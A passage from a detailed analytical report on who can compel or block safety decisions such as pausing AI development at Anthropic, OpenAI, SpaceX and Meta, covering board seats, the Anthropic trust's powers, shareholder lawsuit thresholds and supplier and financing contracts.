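The founders' votes matter less for test decision A, holding back Anthropic's own AI, because the board can make that decision without a stockholder vote. If test decision B, merging with a rival, needed a stockholder vote, the founders could approve or defeat it by themselves. But the board would have to agree first, so four Trust-chosen directors voting together could stop a merger that all seven founders wanted.

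### The director whom employees can accept or reject

The Trust does not have a completely free choice of its four directors. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage of the October draft, describes a special procedure for one of them, the "designated" director. Zinner confirms that the final prospectus kept an extra approval requirement for one of the Trust's seats. The procedure works as follows:

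1. The Trust nominates someone for the designated seat, or decides to remove the current designated director without alleging misconduct.
2. The board's nominating committee considers the decision. If it approves, the Trust gets its way.
3. If the committee refuses, it can send the question to Anthropic's employees.
4. The employees vote, and their decision can prevail over the Trust's.

The Trust therefore controls three board seats and the founders control three others, so the designated director can give either side a majority. This helps explain why Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. However, they can only keep the Trust's candidate out of the designated seat. The procedure gives them no right to fill it themselves or to change who holds the Trust's other three seats.

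The procedure could matter most in removals. For example, the Trust might want the board to pause a dangerous project, but the designated director sides with the three directors whom the founders chose. The Trust then decides to replace that director, who has done nothing improper. If the committee refuses and the employees agree with it, the director stays and the board votes four to three against a pause.

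A reasonable argument for this check is that it partly answers Fried and Reiter's objection to guardians who choose their own successors. A vote by employees, many of whom understand the technology better than the trustees do, could stop the Trust from dismissing a competent director for a poor reason, or a director who wanted more caution than the trustees did.

The committee's composition weakens the argument. Listed companies normally leave nominations to independent directors. Nasdaq exempts a "controlled company", and KSL reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a founder, on the committee. She therefore helps decide whether to contest the appointment of a director who will oversee her, though her influence depends on how the other members vote.

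Employees also have their own interests, because they work for the executives and those who own Class A stock would lose money if a pause lowered its price. *凤凰网* compares the arrangement with OpenAI in 2023, when employees forced the directors to reinstate Sam Altman, and suggests that Anthropic has made this kind of power official. But the formal power of Anthropic's employees is much smaller. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the planned employee stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Employees get a say on the designated seat only after the committee has refused the Trust. They can still threaten to resign, as OpenAI's staff did, and that threat could affect any decision.

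### A board with one empty seat

Jay Kreps's former seat was still vacant in late October, and Anthropic does not seem to have announced a replacement since. Until the Trust fills the seat, the board can split three to three between the Trust's directors and the other three, who are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital.

If the new charter kept the tie-breaking rule that loops found in the old one, Dario Amodei usually has the deciding vote when the board is tied. If it did not, Delaware's default rule applies, and a tied proposal fails because it lacks a majority.

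If the Trust's directors proposed a pause and Amodei opposed it, the pause would fail under either rule. He would vote it down with a casting vote, and it would fall short of a majority under the default rule. Meanwhile, management could continue training the model, assuming the board had already authorised the work. The rules would produce different results if Amodei wanted something that needed fresh board approval, such as a merger. The Trust's three directors could block it under the default rule, but he could outvote them with a casting vote.

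The Trust could restore its majority by filling the vacant seat. If that seat is the designated one, the nominating committee could object and employees might decide whether the appointment goes ahead. Otherwise the Trust can make the appointment without them.

If the Trust's four directors were all in office and agreed, they could order a pause or dismiss Amodei as chief executive, unless the charter or bylaws demand more than a simple majority. They could not remove him from the board, because the founders control the vote for his seat. He would also keep his vote in Founder LLC, and most of the staff might support him.

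Under the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, Popular AI reports. Two directors, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, make up the board's new safety and risk committee. They are well placed to warn the other directors about a dangerous model, even while the Trust lacks a majority.

### Changing the structure or ending the Trust

The founders cannot use their 50.1% to abolish the Trust. Under Delaware's default rules, the board must propose a charter amendment before stockholders vote on it, so a board majority chosen by the Trust could block an amendment by not proposing it. Each class of stock also votes separately on any amendment that would weaken its special rights, so the Trust can veto such changes to Class T stock and the founders can veto them for Class F.

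According to Zinner, the serving trustees, not the founders, still choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying the nominating committee, and they can renew a trustee's term any number of times. The advance notice lets the committee object to a new trustee but not veto the appointment.

After the founders' control has ended, the Trust's powers can still end in two ways, according to *凤凰网*. Ordinary stockholders can end the Trust with an 85% vote, or the Trust can withdraw with the board's approval. If stockholders can also hold such a vote earlier, the number of votes they need depends on whether the Class F share counts.

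If the founders' 50.1% of the vote counts toward the 85% threshold, outside investors cannot reach it without them, because they hold only 49.9%. Even with the founders' support, they would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of all Class A votes. If only Class A stock counts, investors would need 85% of it. *凤凰网*'s reference to ordinary stockholders suggests this second method but does not confirm it.

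The founders might be able to block an 85% vote under the second method too. The Public Benefit Fund's shares are about 5% of the company, which implies roughly 17 billion shares in total. Amazon, Google and the fund hold about a third of these as Class N, so at most about 11 billion are Class A. The founders' 1.7 billion would then be about 15% of the Class A stock, almost exactly what they need to block the vote. This is a rough estimate, and a small change in the totals could put their share above or below the amount they need.

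The founders' block will shrink as they give shares away, though they may keep the votes on some of those shares. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei votes the stock of two charities. Even without the founders' block, the 85% needed to end the Trust is hard to reach at a company with many small investors. If the threshold is 85% of all eligible stock, as it was before the listing, every unvoted share counts against ending the Trust.

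Investors may have a better chance of persuading the Trust to withdraw. The board would have to approve, but the Trust's own directors could supply the votes. If Anthropic needed money badly enough, its trustees could face the kind of pressure that led OpenAI's nonprofit to give up its profit caps. The offering has made such pressure less likely for now, because Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from it and the private sale.

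KSL reports that Anthropic also planned for the possibility that Class T stock would pass to someone not bound by the company's mission. Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but the person choosing most of them might not care how they did so.

### How much stock a plaintiff now needs

The listing greatly reduced the value of the shares that plaintiffs must hold to sue Anthropic's directors for balancing profit and mission badly. While the company was private, section 367 required plaintiffs to hold 2% of its shares. That stake was worth about $19.3 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, assuming all shares had the same value. It would be worth $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL says was expected for the listing.

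Now that Anthropic is listed, plaintiffs need only $2 million of stock, which is about 24,100 shares at the offer price of $83, or about 22,500 at the November 20 closing price of $88.91. They can combine their holdings, so 241 people with 100 shares each, worth $8,300 per person, could meet the threshold at the offer price. Investors bought 1,127 million Class A shares in the offering (Anthropic, 2026), enough for more than 46,000 such groups.

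Amazon and Google could sue over the balancing duty even though they cannot vote for a director, because section 367 bases the right to sue on the number and value of shares held, not on voting rights.

Other rules still prevent many people from suing. A stockholder who sues on the company's behalf must generally have owned stock when the board made the decision, so a campaign group could not wait for Anthropic to release a dangerous model and then buy $2 million of shares to challenge the release. The stockholder would also usually have to go to the board first.

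Plaintiffs who get past these rules must still win under section 365, which sets a lenient test for directors. If an investor sues because the board has withheld a model that could earn billions, the directors can answer that they studied the danger and thought it outweighed the money. If a safety-minded stockholder sues because the board released the model, the directors can answer that they considered the danger but also gave weight to profits and to the people the model would help.

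Anthropic's investors seem to have an argument that OpenAI's investors lack, which is that the board gave profit too little weight on a safety issue. OpenAI's certificate requires directors to ignore stockholders' financial interests on such issues, while the cover of Anthropic's draft prospectus describes only the ordinary balancing duty. But Anthropic's directors would probably win if they had kept a good record of their reasoning.

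A stockholder who sued would have a better chance if the board had barely considered the matter, for example if it had approved a release without asking its safety and risk committee for advice. A court might then order the board to reconsider. Damages would be harder to get if Anthropic's charter exempts directors from paying them for carelessness, as Delaware law allows.

Weak claims can still influence a board. Musk lost his case against OpenAI, but executives had to testify and their private messages became public. Anthropic's directors now face the same risk from many more possible plaintiffs, so they may record their safety decisions more carefully.

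### What Anthropic told investors about profit and slowing down

Anthropic warned investors that their returns would not always come first. The draft prospectus contains a description of the directors' balancing duty and warnings about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Lichtenberg reports. These disclosures also help the company, because someone who bought stock after reading them would struggle to claim that Anthropic had hidden the possibility of a costly safety decision.

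In a close reading of the draft prospectus, Mowshowitz titled one section "Anthropic Does Not Fully Maximize Profits", but thought the company had played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Because a prospectus is meant to sell shares, this emphasis is unsurprising, and the document is weak evidence of what the directors would do if they believed a model was about to cause serious harm.

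It is better evidence of what management plans to do in ordinary circumstances. Mowshowitz says the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. He says Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A board that stopped such work would therefore give up what the company has presented to investors as the basis of its future.

Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down alone. It is willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but wants the other measures in Dario Amodei's proposal to apply across the industry. This fits its reported decision in February 2026 to relax its commitment to pause dangerous models.

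The board still has the power to pause, despite the business plan and this position. Pausing alone would also carry less antitrust risk for Anthropic than the joint slowdown Amodei wants. The company would still have to pay for computing power during a pause. Zinner reports that $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 30, so the money from the offering could cover more than a year of such payments even if sales suffered.

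## What the big corporate investors in OpenAI and Anthropic can require

Amazon and Google cannot elect Anthropic's directors, and Microsoft has no seat on OpenAI's board. But all three sell computing power to companies they have invested in, and some have conditionally promised more money. If a board holds back a model or helps a rival, its company may lose funding it was counting on or face bills it can no longer pay.

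Anthropic filed its main financing contracts, partly redacted, with its draft prospectus in October 2026. OpenAI has also applied for a listing, but confidentially, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Outsiders therefore know its contracts mainly from announcements and press reports.

### Microsoft's licence and the AGI clause

Microsoft's original licence covered the technology OpenAI developed before AGI, but not AGI itself, and OpenAI's nonprofit board decided when OpenAI had reached AGI. This term gave the board power over the investor, whereas most investors' terms limit the board. By declaring AGI, the directors could have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most valuable systems, though Microsoft would probably have challenged the declaration in court.

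OpenAI gave up much of this power in October 2025, in the agreement that accompanied its restructuring. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration that OpenAI had reached AGI, and that Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even if the panel agreed. In February 2026, the two companies confirmed in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed. Two months later they revised their agreement again.

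| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Licence through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Licence through 2032, not exclusive |
| Confidential research methods | Access until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | No change announced |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until the panel verifies AGI | The same share through 2030, up to a total cap |
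| Selling through other clouds | Developers' access to OpenAI's models only through Azure, Microsoft's cloud, until AGI, with some exceptions | Any cloud, but products normally launch first on Azure |
| Buying computing power | $250 billion more of Azure services, but Microsoft loses its right of first refusal | No change announced |

OpenAI (2026) says the payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The software developer Willison (2026) and the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) both take this to mean that the AGI clause is gone. They are clearly right about the payments, but if the October terms on research remain in force, a declaration of AGI could still lead the panel to end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential methods before 2030.

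### Could OpenAI withhold a model from Microsoft?

OpenAI's board could choose test decision A, holding back its own AI from the public, but Microsoft might still have rights to the model. The October agreement counts models "intended for internal deployment or research only" as research, and Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's research. Microsoft did not explain whether these rights entitle it to a copy of such a model or let it offer the model to its own customers. It said only that its rights to models developed after AGI come with "appropriate safety guardrails".

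Unilever needed a new deal to get around the Ben & Jerry's board, but Microsoft already has a licence. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee could try to use its approval right to stop OpenAI from giving Microsoft a dangerous model. But if the licence covered that model, withholding it would breach OpenAI's contract, and Microsoft could sue for damages.

Since October 2025 Microsoft has also been free to pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If it uses OpenAI's technology for this before OpenAI declares AGI, it must stay within computing limits, which Microsoft described as much larger than the systems then used to train leading models. Microsoft could therefore keep developing OpenAI's existing technology during a pause at OpenAI. The April announcement does not mention the computing limits.

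The pause would probably not breach the terms the companies have announced. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, so if a pause reduced OpenAI's sales by $10 billion, it would owe Microsoft $2 billion less, unless its payments had already reached the cap. But OpenAI also contracted to buy $250 billion of Azure services, and training fewer models would not by itself cancel that commitment. The companies have not published the payment schedule or the terms for leaving early.

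The April revision made it easier for OpenAI to assist a rival (test decision B). While Microsoft's rights were exclusive, OpenAI could hardly license its best models to a competitor without Microsoft's agreement. Judging by the announced terms, it now can. Microsoft had an effective veto over mergers in 2019, but neither the October nor the April announcement mentions one. Delaware's default rule requires a majority of the voting shares to approve a merger, so Microsoft's 27% stake at the restructuring would not be enough to block one.

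### How exclusivity gave way

The exclusive terms were already causing tension before April. Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, in a deal that also involved selling OpenAI's technology through Amazon's cloud. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, Directions on Microsoft reports. In February, OpenAI and Microsoft said that certain requests to OpenAI's models from the Amazon partnership would still run on Azure. By the end of April, OpenAI could serve all its products through any cloud.

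Even a contract that strictly constrains a board can therefore be renegotiated within months if both companies want a new deal. Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights, but it stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue and secured payments from OpenAI that no longer depend on AGI. OpenAI's directors would have less bargaining power if they asked for changes during an unpopular pause, with little to offer in return.

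OpenAI also depends on Microsoft in less obvious ways. The Information reported that Broadcom, a chip maker, would finance the production of OpenAI's own chips only if Microsoft agreed to buy about 40% of them. Microsoft could therefore hold up the project by refusing to buy the chips. In one set of OpenAI's accounts, close to half of $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors.

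The financial data firm PitchBook (2026) estimates OpenAI's total infrastructure obligations at about $1.2 trillion, spread across Microsoft, Oracle, Broadcom, Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and others. The total does not show how much OpenAI could cancel, so it is a poor guide to what a pause would cost. Having several suppliers makes OpenAI less dependent on any one of them, but it would have more contracts to renegotiate if it paused.

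### Money that depends on conditions

Investors can also influence a board by promising money that the company will receive only if it meets a condition. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed in 2025 to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but the total could have fallen to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year.

SoftBank lost that influence once the condition was met and it had paid. Fortune (2025) reported that the new agreement with Microsoft lifted long-standing restrictions on OpenAI's ability to raise capital, so OpenAI could also look for money elsewhere. An investor that has already paid cannot withhold the same money to punish a later pause, and can only sell its shares, sue or refuse to invest again.

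Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI was also staged. The companies announced a first payment of $15 billion, with the other $35 billion to follow when certain conditions were met. Until Amazon pays in full, OpenAI's directors have a reason to avoid anything that would prevent those conditions from being met.

### What Anthropic must pay its suppliers

The contracts Anthropic filed show its commitments much more clearly. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) collects the main ones from the draft prospectus. *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story published by KSL, gives the size of the Broadcom lease.

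| Supplier | Commitment | How Anthropic can leave early |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $114.5 billion through July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to remedy |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion through April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to remedy |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion through May 2033 | The same rule, but Anthropic can also cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivered |
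| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
| Broadcom | $125.2 billion for a five-year lease of chips | A default can make much of the rent due at once |

The first three commitments add up to $269.4 billion and apply "regardless of actual usage". If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must generally pay the difference. Its board could stop training without breaking these terms, as long as the company kept paying.

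But the minimums make a pause less attractive, because Anthropic has already promised to pay for the capacity and would save little by stopping a training run. A company that rents computers by the hour would save money, which would offset some of its lost sales. Anthropic could recover some of the idle chips' value by using them to serve more customers or do safety research.

Anthropic had commercial reasons to accept these terms. In the first half of 2025 it spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure. A year later it spent 55% of its $16.3 billion revenue on them, because sales had grown faster than the cost of capacity it had ordered in advance. Advance orders work well while a company grows quickly, but a long pause would put that growth at risk.

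The SpaceXAI contracts leave Anthropic the most room to pause. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month, or roughly $37 billion a year, once all the capacity is available, but from early 2027 either company can end the contracts with 90 days' notice. SpaceXAI, which develops a competing model, can therefore withdraw a large block of Anthropic's computing power, and the terms described in the prospectus do not require Anthropic to breach the contracts first.

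### Google's revenue targets and Amazon's milestones

Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's stock under an agreement signed in March 2026 and promised up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic could request through December 2030. The listing reduced the remaining amount to $10 billion, because the shares Google bought in the private sale counted towards its promise. The remaining funding depends partly on Anthropic meeting targets for its revenue over the previous twelve months. If Anthropic misses a target, Google can defer the money linked to it. Anthropic says it has exceeded every target so far.

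Amazon agreed to provide up to $15 billion in steps of $5 billion, each unlocked when Anthropic reaches a milestone for computing capacity under the two companies' commercial agreements. A fall in revenue would not by itself stop these payments. A board that halted training could miss the milestones if it also delayed installing new chips, but might still reach them if it kept expanding capacity to serve customers. AMD, a chip maker, has up to $2.5 billion left to invest on similar terms.

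The contracts cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%. Each investor can waive its own cap, so the caps do not protect Anthropic's board from an investor that wants to own more. Amazon held 14.6% after the listing, which suggests that it waived its cap or that the contract counts its shares differently.

Before the listing, Amazon also held $6.2 billion of interest-free loans to Anthropic that had not become shares because of the cap. When the loans fell due, Amazon could choose to recover the debt by paying Anthropic less under their commercial agreements (a "set-off"), even if Anthropic had no cash to spare. At least some of the loans became shares when Anthropic went public.

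### Broadcom's notes and the lenders behind the chips

Broadcom supplies Google's specialised AI chips, called TPUs, to Anthropic under the five-year lease. It has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent in notes, a form of debt. As Rijo explains, Anthropic never receives cash. It issues a note in place of a rent payment, and the interest is added to the debt each quarter. The notes can be converted into Anthropic shares.

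The interest rate is 9% a year for notes issued in normal conditions and 13% for those issued during a "Breach Period". If Anthropic issued $10 billion of notes and made no repayments, after three years it would owe about $13.1 billion at 9% or $14.7 billion at 13%. This increase is unpleasant but manageable for a company of Anthropic's size.

Other consequences of a default would be much worse. Anthropic warned investors that if it missed certain payments or failed to meet certain other obligations, a large part of the lease could become due immediately. It might also lose the use of Broadcom's notes when it needed them to pay. Anthropic has already put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more.

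Outside lenders also depend on Anthropic's lease payments. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes a $34.5 billion financing in which a special-purpose company borrows money to buy chips, leases them to Anthropic and uses the lease payments to repay the lenders. Broadcom supports $30 billion of that debt. In October 2026, banks and the investment firm Blackstone announced another $63 billion for chips, again with Broadcom's support, according to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026).

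If Anthropic wanted to reduce its rent during a pause, it would probably need the agreement of Broadcom and some of these lenders, who have no stake in its mission. But Broadcom has a strong reason to avoid a default, because it has promised to cover some of the loss if the chips turn out to be worth less than expected.

### What the filed contracts leave out

US securities rules let a company black out contract terms that it treats as confidential and considers immaterial to investors. Rijo reports that Anthropic withheld chip prices, Google's revenue targets, the capacity amounts tied to Amazon's milestones and several of the prices at which debt converts into shares.

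Without these figures, outsiders cannot calculate how far revenue could fall before Google deferred its money, or how many chip deliveries Anthropic could postpone before Amazon did the same. In some cases, they also cannot calculate how many shares a lender would receive for its debt. These details matter a great deal to anyone asking how long Anthropic could afford to pause, though they matter little to an investor who expects rapid growth.

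Anthropic also filed its investors' rights agreement. Such agreements usually give investors financial information and help with selling their shares, and any consent rights in them usually end when the company goes public. Anthropic had already dropped the charter rule that let this agreement specify which decisions needed special approval. Even if an investor kept a consent right, it could not use that right to make the board resume training.

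### A two-year pause at Anthropic

Suppose Anthropic's board stops training new models but keeps selling its existing ones. Customers gradually move to competitors' newer models, and annual revenue settles at $60 billion. Google's target is secret, so assume it is $80 billion. Because revenue is below that target, Google defers its remaining $10 billion. Anthropic also postpones new chips, misses its milestones and does not receive the $15 billion from Amazon or the $2.5 billion from AMD.

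The company starts with the $117 billion it expected to keep from the listing. Its committed payments are about $70 billion in the first year, close to the $70.7 billion that Zinner reports for the twelve months after September 2026. We assume that these payments rise to $120 billion in the second year as more capacity arrives, and that all other costs are $20 billion a year.

| Billions of dollars | First year | Second year |
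|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 60 | 60 |
| Committed payments | 70 | 120 |
| Other costs | 20 | 20 |
| Shortfall | 30 | 80 |
| Left from the listing at year end | 87 | 7 |

All the figures except the listing money and the first year's payments are invented, and the example leaves out Anthropic's other savings. But it shows how the pressure on Anthropic would build. In the first year, the investors could do little more than defer $27.5 billion that Anthropic did not yet need. By the end of the second year, the company would be unable to pay its bills without that money.

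Assuming equal lease payments, about $75 billion of the Broadcom lease would still be outstanding if Anthropic missed its rent in the third year. Much of it could fall due at once. Google and Amazon could also demand their minimum payments. Anthropic would then have to raise money from investors who wanted training to resume, renegotiate with its suppliers, or sell the company.

The board could delay that point by cancelling the SpaceXAI contracts, paying some rent with Broadcom's notes, or selling new shares before its position became desperate. A pause of six months or a year looks affordable under these terms. For a pause of several years, the directors would need their suppliers' cooperation, even though no supplier has the right to end the pause.

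### Merging with a rival or putting pressure on one

The same contracts have different effects on test decisions B and C.

| Contract | B: merge with or assist a rival | C: lawful pressure on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence from OpenAI | Microsoft keeps its licence, but OpenAI can license others too | OpenAI risks damages if it cuts Microsoft off |
| Anthropic's minimum purchases | Still due, and a merged company would inherit them | Still due, even to a supplier that is the target |
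| Google's and Amazon's promised funding | At risk if Anthropic stops selling its own models or adding capacity | No known effect |
| Broadcom's lease and notes | No default while Anthropic pays the rent | No known effect |
| SpaceXAI's computing power | Either side can end it after early 2027 | SpaceXAI could respond by ending it |

Under Delaware law, the company that survives a merger takes on both companies' debts, so Anthropic's suppliers might welcome a merger with a richer competitor. But many loan and supply contracts treat a change of control as a default, so a board would have to check each one before signing a merger agreement. If Anthropic instead stopped competing and gave its research to a rival, it would have less revenue but the same bills, leaving it in a similar financial position to the long pause.

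Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has disclosed any term that penalises it for lobbying, which is one form of decision C. Refusing to supply a rival that is also an investor would be riskier. For example, Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud, so if Anthropic cut Amazon off to slow Amazon's AI work, Anthropic would lose some of its own customers and might have to pay damages.

### Investors that compete with the companies they fund

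Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI all develop their own AI models. Amazon and Microsoft have invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Five of the seven companies that bought Anthropic's stock in the private sale also supply it with chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners.

Google's 13.4% stake in Anthropic was worth roughly $190 billion at the offer price, so if a pause at Anthropic halved the share price, Google would lose about $95 billion on paper. But Google's own models would gain customers, and Anthropic would still owe Google the minimum payments. Google therefore has less reason to fight a pause than an investor that owns only shares. It might even benefit from a pause that Anthropic's directors chose purely for safety reasons.

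An industry-wide slowdown, by contrast, would reduce Google's sales of its own models, the value of its stake in Anthropic and possibly demand for its chips. Broadcom projects about $115 billion of revenue from AI chips in its 2027 financial year and $230 billion the year after, and binding limits on training could make those targets impossible to meet. These investors have the strongest reason to resist a board when it seeks limits on the whole industry, but their contracts give them few ways to stop it.

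Anthropic warned that Broadcom's double role as supplier and lender creates "potential conflicts of interest" that could affect its access to computing power. So far the concern is about what suppliers might do, and Zinner points out that these contractual rights aren't evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. The clearest case of pressure from an investor is still Microsoft's 2023 offer to hire OpenAI's staff, which did not depend on a contract with OpenAI.

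### What competition authorities found

Competition authorities have examined whether these partnerships gave the investors too much influence. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The study found that the cloud companies had received, to varying degrees, consultation rights, some control and exclusivity rights, and a share of revenue. The AI companies had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services.

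The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for AI companies to change suppliers and could give investors sensitive technical and business information that competitors lack. The second concern matters for decision A because an investor that sees a withheld model's results may learn how to build something similar. The study did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined whether the investors had acquired "material influence", a lower standard than control. It closed its review of Amazon in September 2024 because Anthropic's British business was too small to qualify. In November it decided that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy since 2019 but had not since gained actual control. The European Commission found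 in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI.

These decisions support the view that no investor could give either board orders. But the authorities were deciding whether a merger had taken place, not whether an investor could make a safety decision unaffordable, and they ruled before the 2026 contracts. Since then, Microsoft has lost its exclusive rights at OpenAI, and Anthropic has committed to paying its investors far more. If a long pause left Anthropic so short of money that Google or Amazon offered to buy it outright, the authorities could review the purchase as a merger and oppose it.

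## AI companies controlled by founders or parent companies

No corporate investor in OpenAI or Anthropic can give orders to that company's board. SpaceX and Meta each have a founder with enough votes to do so, and Google DeepMind's leaders answer to a parent company. None of these three developers has a mission guardian, which makes them useful to compare with OpenAI and Anthropic.

Fried and Reiter trace the use of guardians to three beliefs: that a company should benefit society as a whole, that directors chosen by investors can't be trusted to run it that way, and that guardians can represent society effectively. Founder control also addresses the distrust of investors, since a founder with most of the votes is free of their control. But it gives nobody the power to overrule the founder on society's behalf.

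### Elon Musk's votes at SpaceX

Musk set up xAI, which develops the Grok models, in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada. The company gave up that status in 2024, the year he sued OpenAI over its mission. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of the prospectus for its stock market listing, in March 2025 xAI acquired the company that owned the social network X, and in February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI. Musk controlled the companies on both sides of each deal.

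SpaceX, a Texas corporation, listed its shares in June 2026. Its Class A shares have one vote each and its Class B shares have ten. According to the draft prospectus, Musk would have 82.3% of the votes after the listing if the banks handling the sale took up their option on extra shares, and SpaceX announced that they did so in full. He owned about 46% of all the shares, including some that he keeps only if certain performance conditions are met.

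Class B holders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, or five on a board of eight. Musk's overall majority lets him choose the others too. Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove him as a director, chairman or chief executive, and he has more than 90% of them. Pension fund overseers wrote in a letter that "as a mathematical matter" he can be fired only if he votes against himself (Fortune, 2026).

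These rules let Musk replace a majority of SpaceX's board in a day, which nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic can do alone. Suppose he wants SpaceX to stop training AI models and the directors refuse. He can remove the five Class B directors in writing, without a reason, a meeting or notice to other stockholders. He can fill their seats the same way, and the new majority could approve his plan that day.

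### Suing SpaceX's directors

Texas law lets a listed company require shareholders to hold a minimum stake before they can bring a derivative suit. SpaceX chose the highest minimum allowed, 3% of its shares, worth about $53 billion at the expected offer price of $135. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* puts the figure at $37 billion, based on an earlier valuation. At Anthropic, a shareholder with $2 million of stock can now sue directors for balancing profit and mission badly.

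Stockholders can combine their shares to reach 3%, but few could reach that threshold alone. Apart from Musk, the only holder listed in the draft prospectus with a large enough stake was Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX director whose investment firm, Valor, held about 3.8%. Valor also leases computing equipment to the AI business under contracts worth about $20 billion, so it has a strong reason to stay on good terms with Musk.

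Plaintiffs who reach the threshold must then overcome a legal presumption that the directors acted properly. They have to prove a breach of duty that involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. Directors would very rarely be liable under that test for an honest decision to pause AI development, however expensive the pause.

A stockholder can also sue over a personal loss without owning 3%, but SpaceX's bylaws prohibit class actions and jury trials. The bylaws require nearly all disputes to go to the Texas Business Court, or to arbitration if another court refuses to transfer a case to it. Someone who paid $13,500 for 100 shares and lost a fifth of the money would have a claim for $2,700, which would barely cover a lawyer's fees. The Texas Lawbook reports that governance advocates consider class actions "essential to remedying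 widespread harms".

Courts may not uphold all of these barriers. A federal court has enforced a similar ownership threshold at another Texas company, but SpaceX acknowledges that no court has tested its view that federal securities claims can be confined to a state court.

### When the founder has a personal interest

Musk and his fellow directors face the greatest legal risk when they have something to gain personally. SpaceX's charter protects directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty, bad faith or taking an improper benefit. This matters because Musk also runs several other companies, including the carmaker Tesla, which has its own AI projects.

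The charter reduces even this risk by allowing Musk to compete with SpaceX and giving up the company's claim to certain business opportunities that he or other directors come across. If he took a promising AI project to Tesla, SpaceX's stockholders might have no case. They would have a stronger case if he made SpaceX abandon its own AI work so that Tesla could profit, though they would still need 3% of the shares to sue on the company's behalf.

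A possible merger of Tesla and SpaceX shows how such a conflict slows a founder down. Dow (2026) reports in *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders* that both boards formed special committees in October 2026 to explore a merger. Boards use these committees so that directors without a conflict can negotiate in the founder's place. Texas law lets SpaceX ask a court at the outset whether the committee's members are independent, and anyone who challenges that ruling later needs new facts.

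Musk can carry the vote at SpaceX by himself, but a merger with Tesla also needs approval from holders of more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026). Musk owned about 20% of Tesla in November 2025. If he still does and votes in favour, the merger would need the votes of about 38% of the remaining shares, and unvoted shares count against it. The companies had not settled terms by early December. *SpaceX-Tesla merger could provide 56% voting control for Elon Musk* (Mullick, 2026) reports that Musk could hold a smaller majority of votes in the combined company than he does at SpaceX.

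For test decision B, merging with or assisting a rival, it therefore matters who the rival is. Musk could quickly approve SpaceX's side of a merger with an unrelated AI developer, but a deal with another of his own companies would give plaintiffs their best argument.

### Mark Zuckerberg's votes at Meta

Meta develops advanced AI models. Its founder, chairman and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has 61% of the votes with only about 13% of the shares, according to PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a stockholder proposal. Like Musk, he owns nearly all of a class of stock with extra votes.

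Zuckerberg bears much less of the cost of his decisions than Musk does. If a pause in AI development reduced each company's value by $100 billion, he would lose about $13 billion on paper and Musk about $46 billion. Other stockholders would lose the rest.

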